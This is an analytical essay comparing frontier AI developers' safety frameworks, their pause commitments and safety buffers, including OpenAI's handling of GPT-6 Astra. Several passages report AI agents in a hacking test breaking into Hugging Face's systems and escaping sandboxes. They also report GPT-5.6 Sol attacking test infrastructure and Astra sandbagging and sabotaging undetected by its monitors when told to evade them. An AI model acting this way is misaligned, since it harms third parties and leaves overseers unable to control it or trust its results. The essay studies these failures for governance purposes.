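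OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web and on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biological and chemical risk and activated the corresponding safeguards. The company called this a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to cyber risk in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model whose system card describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High in that area.

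According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of Google DeepMind's critical levels but had passed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks. Google DeepMind used this early warning as intended, planning more frequent cyber tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Google was less certain about Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in the summary of its frontier safety assessment, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. The blogger also reported that Argon was much more likely to recognise when it was being tested, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, low scores are weaker evidence that it is safe.

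The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google first gave only trusted cybersecurity partners access to Argon because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to keep improving its guardrails before a wider release. About two weeks later, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Argon was available in the Gemini app, and Google was starting the same staged release for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. If Argon's wider release was waiting on the guardrails, they must have been nearly ready at launch.

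| Date | Model | Capability in question | Shown or not excluded | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices with weapons | Not excluded | Active at release |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Helping with cyber attacks | Alert threshold passed, critical level not reached | Google DeepMind sped up its work on them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping novices cause biological harm | Not excluded | Active at release |
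| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber attacks | Not excluded | Active at release |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Various thresholds | Not excluded | Restricted access while Google improved its guardrails |

These cases show that companies will sometimes act without proof of danger. However, each developer either had the safeguards ready or could restrict access for a short time, so it remains unclear what a company would do if the safeguards were years away. Restricting access also does little to protect the weights from theft.

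The cannot-rule-out standard itself gives no lead time. A developer needs its safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and it can anticipate that point only by forecasting. Security against state attackers may take years to build, so the forecasts would have to extend much further ahead than the next round of tests.

A developer may also become unable to rule out a dangerous capability because its model has solved every task in a test, as Mythos Preview did with AISI's longest tasks. The developer then has to find harder tests quickly or apply safeguards that the model may not need. The more burdensome those safeguards are, the more tempting it will be to accept a weak argument that the model is safe.

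### Whether outsiders can check an unstated margin

Critics object that outsiders cannot check a safety margin that a company does not state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study led by the organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and made this criticism of Google DeepMind. The company's September 2025 framework scored 10 percent for how often it committed the company to testing. The reviewers inferred that the testing frequency depended on a safety buffer, which the framework did not describe. They also objected to waiting for a noticeable jump in capability before testing again, because by then the jump might be too large for the safeguards.

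Anthropic scored 100 percent on the same criterion because it was the only company to state an interval in both calendar time and compute. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 percent for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

A high mark here means that a company has stated an interval, but it is little evidence that the interval is short enough. Anthropic received full marks even though it had dropped the buffer that was meant to be larger than the interval. On another criterion, for monitoring changes in outside risks, Google DeepMind scored 50 percent, partly because it was willing to move its alert thresholds if progress sped up. That flexibility, though useful, makes the size of the buffer harder to check.

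To check a buffer, even one stated as 6x, an outsider also needs to know where the capability threshold is. In February 2025, Google DeepMind defined one critical level as a substantial acceleration of AI progress and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The SaferAI reviewers recorded that the September version removed the example and referred only to "historical rates".

This also makes the frameworks harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the reviewers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to keep a buffer of unspecified size. The GovAI reviewer found that version 3.1 relies on Google DeepMind's internal judgement and does not specify when outside experts would be involved or what information they would receive.

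Anthropic's defence is that nobody knows enough to justify a precise number. This is persuasive, because Anthropic had never shown that its tests triggered at one-sixth of the dangerous level, so outsiders could not have checked the 6x figure either.

Anthropic gave up the more useful practice of setting its tests in advance. A published test and pass mark let outsiders see when a company has crossed its own threshold. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could choose new tests and decide what the results meant after seeing how the model performed. It promised to publish summaries of its reports when it released a model, but by then it would already have made the decision.

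Developers could make their margins easier to check without claiming more precision than they have. Before each round of tests, a developer could publish its forecast of the scores and what it means by "unlikely", then compare the forecast with the results. After several rounds, outsiders would have a record of its forecasting errors and could judge whether its margin was wide enough to cover them. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the forecasts but did not specifically commit Anthropic to publishing them.

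## What a policy requires once a model has passed the buffer

A wide margin makes overshoot less likely, but tests and forecasts will sometimes fail, and a developer needs rules for what to do then. The right response depends on where the model is when the developer finds out:

- A model sets off the trigger while it is still below the capability threshold.
- A model passes the capability threshold during training.
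- A model already on sale turns out to be more capable than its tests showed.
- A model reaches a level for which its developer has not yet defined safeguards.

If the trigger fires while the model is still below the threshold, the buffer has worked. All other cases are overshoot, and more than one can occur at once. In August 2026, while still developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the highest cyber level in the company's framework. The 2025 version of that framework specified no safeguards for that level.

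### Anthropic's instructions from 2023

Anthropic's 2023 policy covers each of these cases. Suppose again that the alert threshold is 100 on a scale of effective compute and the danger begins at 600.

If a model tests at 396, Anthropic activates the next level's security or pauses training until that security is ready. The company must also define that level before it resumes training.

If Anthropic tests the model late and finds it at 700, the company must immediately lock down access to the weights. Its chief executive, its head of information security and others then meet to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to delete. Afterwards the company investigates how it missed the threshold and changes the policy, for example to require more frequent testing.

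Locking down the weights reduces the number of people and machines through which a thief could reach them, while deleting them leaves no weights to steal. But after deletion, Anthropic would still have the code, data and methods to train the model again, and it would have lost the model it needs to test its new safeguards. The policy has no criterion for how dangerous a model must be before Anthropic deletes it. The executives making that decision would have a strong financial reason to find locked storage sufficient, because the model would have cost a great deal to train.

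A released model is harder to deal with because customers are already using it. Suppose Anthropic sells a model that seemed to be at 90 and later discovers that it passes the ASL-3 tests with better prompting. The company stops offering the model to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks. If it finds an emergency, it quickly adds the minimum safeguards that would let existing customers continue responsibly. It also investigates the failure and changes its policy.

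Anthropic expected that it usually would not have to withdraw the model, because a model that passes the tests is above 100 but probably still below 600. That holds only if the testers' error is small, and several techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed could take a model from 90 to well past 600.

Anthropic's example of a deadline for fixing a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, was half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If an attacker would need ten days to cause that harm, the company would have five days to fix the weakness.

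In 2023 Anthropic had not defined any safety level above ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4, and tests for it, before it continued training any model that had met the ASL-3 trigger. This works if models advance one level at a time. If a single training run took a model from ASL-2 to ASL-4, Anthropic would have to pause while it wrote the definition, designed the tests and put the security measures in place, which could take years.

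### What Anthropic changed in 2024

Under the cannot-rule-out standard, a model could need ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic's 2024 policy set out what the company would do in that case.

Anthropic's first resort was an interim measure, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve if it gave the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard but was quicker or simpler to put in place. For a deployed model, the company might block some answers, send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that disrupted customers least. To protect the weights, it might keep them on an isolated network used for nothing else.

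Interim measures can be as safe as the full standard, and faster to introduce, because they make the model less useful. For example, keeping the weights on an isolated network makes them hard to steal, but also hard to use for research or to serve customers. A company can accept that for a few weeks, but if the security required by the full standard takes years to build, the interim measure has much the same effect as shelving the model.

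If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw a released model and replace it with one below the threshold until the safeguards were ready. If it could not protect the weights, it would delete them. In 2023 the company had promised only to consider deletion. It expected to need the new, stricter rule rarely.

While one model lacked the ASL-3 security it required, the 2024 policy also barred Anthropic from training another with the same or greater effective compute. If a run reached that level of compute, the company would pause it until the security was in place and adequate for the new model. Safeguards against misuse by customers did not have to be ready.

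This rule has a weakness when a model has far overshot the capability threshold, because it limits other training runs by the level of the model that lacks its safeguards rather than by the threshold. If that model is at 700, another run can continue to just below 700, even though the danger begins at 600. The new model would then need the same safeguards, and Anthropic would have two dangerous models to protect.

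The policy's check for ASL-4 was incomplete at first, because Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 thresholds when it adopted the rule.

Anthropic also promised to rehearse its emergency procedures, including those for a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak. Rehearsals are useful because a company that has never stopped a large training run may not know how long that takes or who has the authority to order it.

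### Google DeepMind's conditions for continuing

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, mentioned pausing development or deployment if safeguards were not ready. Version 3.1, from April 2026, instead sets conditions under which the company accepts a model's risk and continues.

When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as help with cyber attacks, Google DeepMind can develop it further and use it internally if the weights are secure enough. The company needs safeguards against misuse only before releasing the model externally. For the critical levels for automated AI research, it also needs safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

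Google DeepMind will not release such a model until the responsible internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Its condition for security is looser. The company recommends a security level for each critical level but can decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. A model could therefore stay in training without the recommended security if rivals protected theirs no better.

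Google DeepMind argues that strong security achieves little for society unless the whole industry adopts it. This is reasonable, since a thief can steal a similar model from a less careful company. But if every company follows this reasoning, none has to improve its security first. OpenAI has a similar exception for when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but its conditions are tighter. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is reducing its requirements, find that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

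Google DeepMind's conditions for accepting risk do not mention a pause or the deletion of weights. A model that failed them would pose an unacceptable risk for further development, which implies that development should stop, but the company does not set out the steps. After releasing a model, the company may update its risk assessment and safeguards based on monitoring. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the government.

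### Why OpenAI's highest level applies during development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and that a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI also requires some security for High models during development.

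A model is Critical for cyber risk if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Such a model is dangerous to its developer even before customers have access to it. One person with access could use it against military or industrial systems, or against OpenAI's own infrastructure. The model might also act against its instructions. OpenAI already noted at the High level that a model able to work independently for long periods might get around the monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach) used to control it. If it did, OpenAI would lose its means of managing every other risk.

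OpenAI had not specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model would require, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. Read literally, the rule let OpenAI resume once it had specified these measures, even if it had not implemented them, but other passages in its policy required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

*Sufficiently* is not quantified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention a level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

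OpenAI's framework has no stated buffer below Critical. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. In practice, the High rating was the only published warning that a Critical model might be coming.

The table summarises what each developer's rules require.

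| Situation | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires below the threshold | Activate the next safeguards or pause training | Treat the model as past the threshold | Assess the risk and draw up a response plan | Start work on safeguards |
| A model passes the threshold in training | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them | Use interim measures, and delete the weights if these fail | Continue if the weights are secure enough | High: apply security controls. Critical: have all safeguards in place during development |
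| A released model proves more capable | Accept no new customers and add safeguards if needed | Use interim measures or substitute a weaker model | Update the risk assessment and safeguards as needed | Repeat the assessment as testing methods improve |
| The developer has defined no safeguards for the level | Pause until the level has a definition and security | Rule out ASL-4 before release | Choose measures when a model reaches the level | Halt development until there is a standard |

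### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was first tested in the summer of 2026, soon after an accident involving other models. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the accident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then rated High, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Deactivating a model takes it out of use but doesn't necessarily delete its weights.

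Astra played no part in the breach, but OpenAI responded by restricting its research in general, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says this included some of Astra's training.

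On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and the past few days' test results, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, with limits on advanced cyber work.

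#### Whether the trigger came before the capability

OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after its first warning. Those days count as lead time only if Astra gained the capability during them. This is possible, because some training continued in August. But OpenAI attributed its conclusion to more evidence and additional tests, which suggests that Astra already had the capability on 7 August, or was very close to it.

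The evidence came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

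The attacks on the browser and the operating system match the definition of Critical more closely than the benchmark score does. Given these results, the model had probably been past the threshold for some time before OpenAI finished checking. The cannot-rule-out standard let OpenAI act 25 days earlier than if it had waited for proof, but it provided no warning before the model gained the capability.

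#### What OpenAI did with seven months

OpenAI first rated a model High for cyber risk in February 2026, about six months before the warning about Astra and seven months before it declared that model Critical. If the High rating counts as the alert, OpenAI had about as much notice as Anthropic's original buffer would have given at best.

The company mainly describes using those months to stop customers from misusing its models. It says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect cyber abuse from a model's internal activity, and it used automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks that work on many requests.

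OpenAI was less prepared for harm during development. It already monitored its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and other model use involving tools. It widened monitoring after the Hugging Face breach and again after the finding about Astra. The table shows which protections came before the breach and which came after.

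| Protection | Before the breach | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Against misuse by customers | Refusal training, classifiers and action against abusive accounts | More reliable refusals and a stricter policy for high-risk accounts |
| Monitoring of internal work | Coding agents, long sessions and frontier training runs | All reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then all tool use by Astra |
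| Isolation of research systems | Sandboxes that agents were able to escape | Stronger sandboxes and separation from the internet and other internal networks |
| Protection of Astra's weights | Existing security controls | Encryption and tighter access |
| Checks before internal use | Existing alignment research and tests | Tests that a model must pass first, followed by a period of restricted use |

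OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the last two additions and confirms that OpenAI introduced strict controls after the breach, then strengthened them when it found soon afterwards that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI was already securing its research systems when the test results came in because of an accident unrelated to Astra's trigger. Without the breach, it would have had to start much of this work on 7 August.

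OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, it mainly needed to apply those safeguards to its own research rather than invent new ones. This would explain how it finished enough of the work in a few weeks to restart its largest run.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which may be one reason the company did not introduce it earlier. Detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to slower, more powerful systems. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection,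 even if OpenAI met both time limits.

The Hugging Face breach also suggests that OpenAI's threshold for full safeguards during development was too high. At the High level, the framework required security controls, plus safeguards against misbehavior if the model was used internally at large scale. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, took part in an attack on another company during a test. In a later simulation with the hardest tasks from that test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards. Astra, the more capable model, made no such attempt. A capability threshold therefore misses part of the danger during development, which also depends on how a model tends to behave.

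#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met its new controls. It could defend this because it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so those controls were the least it could have done.

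OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical. That run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI presumably expected to be more capable. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe many requirements but do not identify them as the Critical standard that the framework called for, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI met its condition for resuming or replaced it.

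OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before a model became Critical, but it did not. The revision was still to come on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document being rewritten dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the changes to its safety practices were part of a general tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

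There is a good case that OpenAI acted responsibly. It disclosed the finding within a day, delayed commercially valuable work, and reported that the new security had been very costly and had greatly delayed its research. A company that ignored its framework would have done none of this. But OpenAI alone judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, using a standard it had not published, while it was waiting to release its most capable model.

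OpenAI's monitoring also became less reliable for Astra, the model that most needed it. The monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results still reduce confidence in both the monitoring and any future test meant to show that a similar model is below a threshold.

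None of the three posts claims that Astra's weights would be safe from a state, though states have strong reasons to want a model that can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI could improve its monitoring and isolation in weeks. But if it had made security against the most capable states a condition of continuing, the estimates by RAND and the SL5 Task Force imply that it would have had to wait years.

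### Restricting the model or restricting the capability

OpenAI released Astra to the public, describing it as the most capable model it had ever "broadly deployed". It restricted only the most advanced cyber work, first to a small group of testers and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. By contrast, earlier in 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group.

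Both approaches resemble the vetted-user access in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic's example was a biology model that might help cancer researchers. The 2024 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic planned to consider staged releases and different levels of access for models with advanced cyber abilities.

Restricting the whole model gives stronger protection against misuse, because an attacker without access has nothing to jailbreak. With Astra, every user reaches the same underlying model, and OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers and account checks to block access to its dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards have to stop the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's approach does give ordinary users a better model for their other work, though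 the company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks.

OpenAI had also tried the stricter approach. In April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026), the company announced that GPT-5.5 Cyber, a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws, would be available only to "critical cyber defenders" who submitted their credentials and intended use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had previously criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos in the same way.

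Neither kind of restriction affects how a model behaves inside the company. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. No customer took part in those incidents, so vetting customers more carefully would not have prevented them.

For cyber risk, a restricted release has a further benefit that it would not have for most weapons. Defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable, which reduces the harm the same capability can do later. OpenAI, for example, began reporting to V8's maintainers the two unknown flaws that Astra had found. How much defenders can repair depends on how soon another company's model catches up. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview.

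## Whether the commitment to pause survives, and limits on speed as a substitute

A company gives up nothing by promising to pause while its models are far below the dangerous level. Once a model sets off the trigger, the company has to pause even though customers may be waiting for that model and rivals may have a similar one. It therefore has the strongest reason to drop the commitment just when the commitment would begin to protect the public, and it can do so because it wrote the commitment and can rewrite it.

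How much ground a company loses by pausing depends on the length of the pause and how close its rivals are. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and has to stop for twelve months, RAND's estimate of the time needed for the most urgent security measures. It would restart nine months behind that rival, and perhaps behind Chinese developers too. If it had prepared its safeguards in advance and had to stop for only six weeks, it would keep about half of its lead.

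Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue.

### How Anthropic's exceptions widened

In 2023, Anthropic allowed an exception to its promise to pause only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI would help with the defence, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

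A footnote in the 2024 policy made the exception much broader, so that an ordinary commercial rival could trigger it. It covered any developer that passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

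Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the rule itself. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It argues that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If the careful ones stop while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

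This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. If attackers can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same ability adds little danger. But each company that continues adds its own risk of an accident. Suppose each of two companies has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model, independently of the other. The chance of at least one such accident is 10 percent if one company stops and 19 percent if both continue, so the second company almost doubles the risk by continuing.

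Anthropic also argues that it does more good at the frontier than behind it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The second concession weakens the case against pausing, because a company that lost its lead would keep some of its influence.

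The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects competition from rivals as a reason not to pause. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, and he supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The principle is persuasive if one company's stopping would delay the catastrophe. Anthropic disputes that it would, because it expects the remaining developers to reach the same capabilities at about the same time with worse protections.

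Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he still makes one promise to stop, which is that Anthropic would do so if it ever came to believe otherwise. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but its condition is a change of mind among the company's leaders. No test result would require that change, and outsiders couldn't observe it.

### What version 3.0 still requires

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promotes its recommendations for the industry through example and lobbying, but doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally.

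| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends that every frontier developer be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security at about RAND's level 4 |
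| Sabotage by AI systems on which a company relies heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research in AI or other sensitive fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and assess its models' alignment | Neither states nor the company's own insiders gain significant help, and the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

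Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on basic weapons help and sabotage. The gap is widest for advanced weapons, where ASL-3 security is close to RAND's level 3, one level short of the protection against state-backed groups that Anthropic thinks developers would probably need. The earlier policies would have required a developer in this position to pause until it had built the stronger security. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic continue with the weaker security if it judges the benefits to be worth the risk and explains why.

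Anthropic has also stopped listing required controls for future safety levels because it found such lists too rigid. It uses the term ASL (AI Safety Level) only for protections it already has. For later models, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, and admits that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good argument.

Several events still trigger a duty:

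| Event | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report | Publish a new one, covering its models' abilities, the safeguards and the overall risk |
| It releases a significantly more capable model | Publish an account of how the model changes the latest report's analysis |
| It finds that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models | Publish the same kind of account within 30 days |
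| A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version omits important information | Have at least one outside reviewer assess the fuller version |
| Its case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that rivals already pose | Obtain approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
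| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

A model counts as highly capable if it could greatly accelerate the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as AI, energy or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, using the same threshold as its 2024 policy, a doubling of the average pace of progress.

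The two promises to delay apply when Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting, either because it has a clear lead or because its rivals all take strong precautions. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Both promises also require "clear" or "strong" evidence. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so Anthropic will often be uncertain and have to use its own judgement. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

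The new duties mostly concern disclosure and are stricter than the old ones in some ways. Anthropic has to report on models it uses internally, admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and give its staff the full reports. Outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticisms as long as they protect confidential details. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. The reviewers receive a report within a week of it going to the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the company has decided. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in future.

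The largest omission for a safety buffer is an alert threshold. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements than the one for automated research, but it did not define any. This omission mattered by November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR had found Anthropic's models to be improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This suggests that the company was near the doubled pace at which its strictest remaining duties begin, though METR may not have used the same baseline as Anthropic.

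Anthropic can also change these duties. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company will publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. California law adds little protection here. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in version 3.0 would not by itself show that the company had broken the framework state law requires it to follow.

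#### Holding developers to their earlier promises

Retroactive if-then commitments are one proposed response to repeated revision. A developer would act as though it had written its commitments several years ago, and apply the safeguards it would have promised then. People who set a threshold long before any model approaches it do not know what they will have to give up to keep the promise, so they have less reason to choose a convenient threshold.

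Anthropic's autonomy threshold is a useful test of this idea. In 2024, the company downgraded it from a trigger for ASL-3 to an early warning, explaining in the policy's changelog that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. A retroactive commitment would have kept the trigger, which would have imposed costly safeguards for no benefit if Anthropic was right to drop it, but would have been a valuable restraint if the company had talked itself out of an inconvenient rule.

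Old thresholds are sometimes wrong because the people who set them knew less, and people will disagree about what a company would have promised had it considered the question. Using the company's published texts avoids that disagreement. A developer could treat such a text, for example Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 security, as binding until it published evidence that the text had been too cautious. The developer could still change course as it learned more, but it would be harder to abandon a safeguard only because rivals had none.

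### Slowing progress instead of stopping it

Since a company that stops alone may fall behind, Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should limit how fast capabilities advance, without halting training, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei was responding partly to the Hugging Face breach and partly to AI having begun to speed up its own development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

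Slower progress has the same effect on lead time as a larger buffer. With Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, a fourfold interval between tests and a month of testing, a developer that wanted twelve months to build safeguards without pausing would need effective compute to grow by only about 1.45x a year:

4 × 1.45^(13/12) ≈ 6

At the historical average of 35x a year, effective compute doubles about five times a year. At 1.45x it takes almost two years to double, so progress would have to fall to about a tenth of its average speed. If the developer had prepared well enough to finish in six months, progress could be twice as fast as that, at one doubling a year. A modest slowdown therefore cannot replace a pause or early preparation, but it can stop the buffer from shrinking. If AI assistance raised growth to 1,000x a year, Anthropic's 2023 buffer would lose half of its 42 days of slack, and a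 speed limit could prevent that.

#### What a waiting period delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 put numbers on the general proposal. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei says this ranges from writing code that filters training data to the full form, in which models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks the full form may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

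Amodei's proposed limit is a waiting period, a fixed delay before a company may use a new model to develop more capable ones. In the passages Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency increase it substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times, the company may lengthen the wait over time.

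The waiting period does not halt training. Researchers can continue to use the previous model, and a training run already under way can go on. How much the rule delays the next model depends on how much the new model would have helped. In simplified form:

delay = waiting period × (1 − pace with the old model ÷ pace with the new model)

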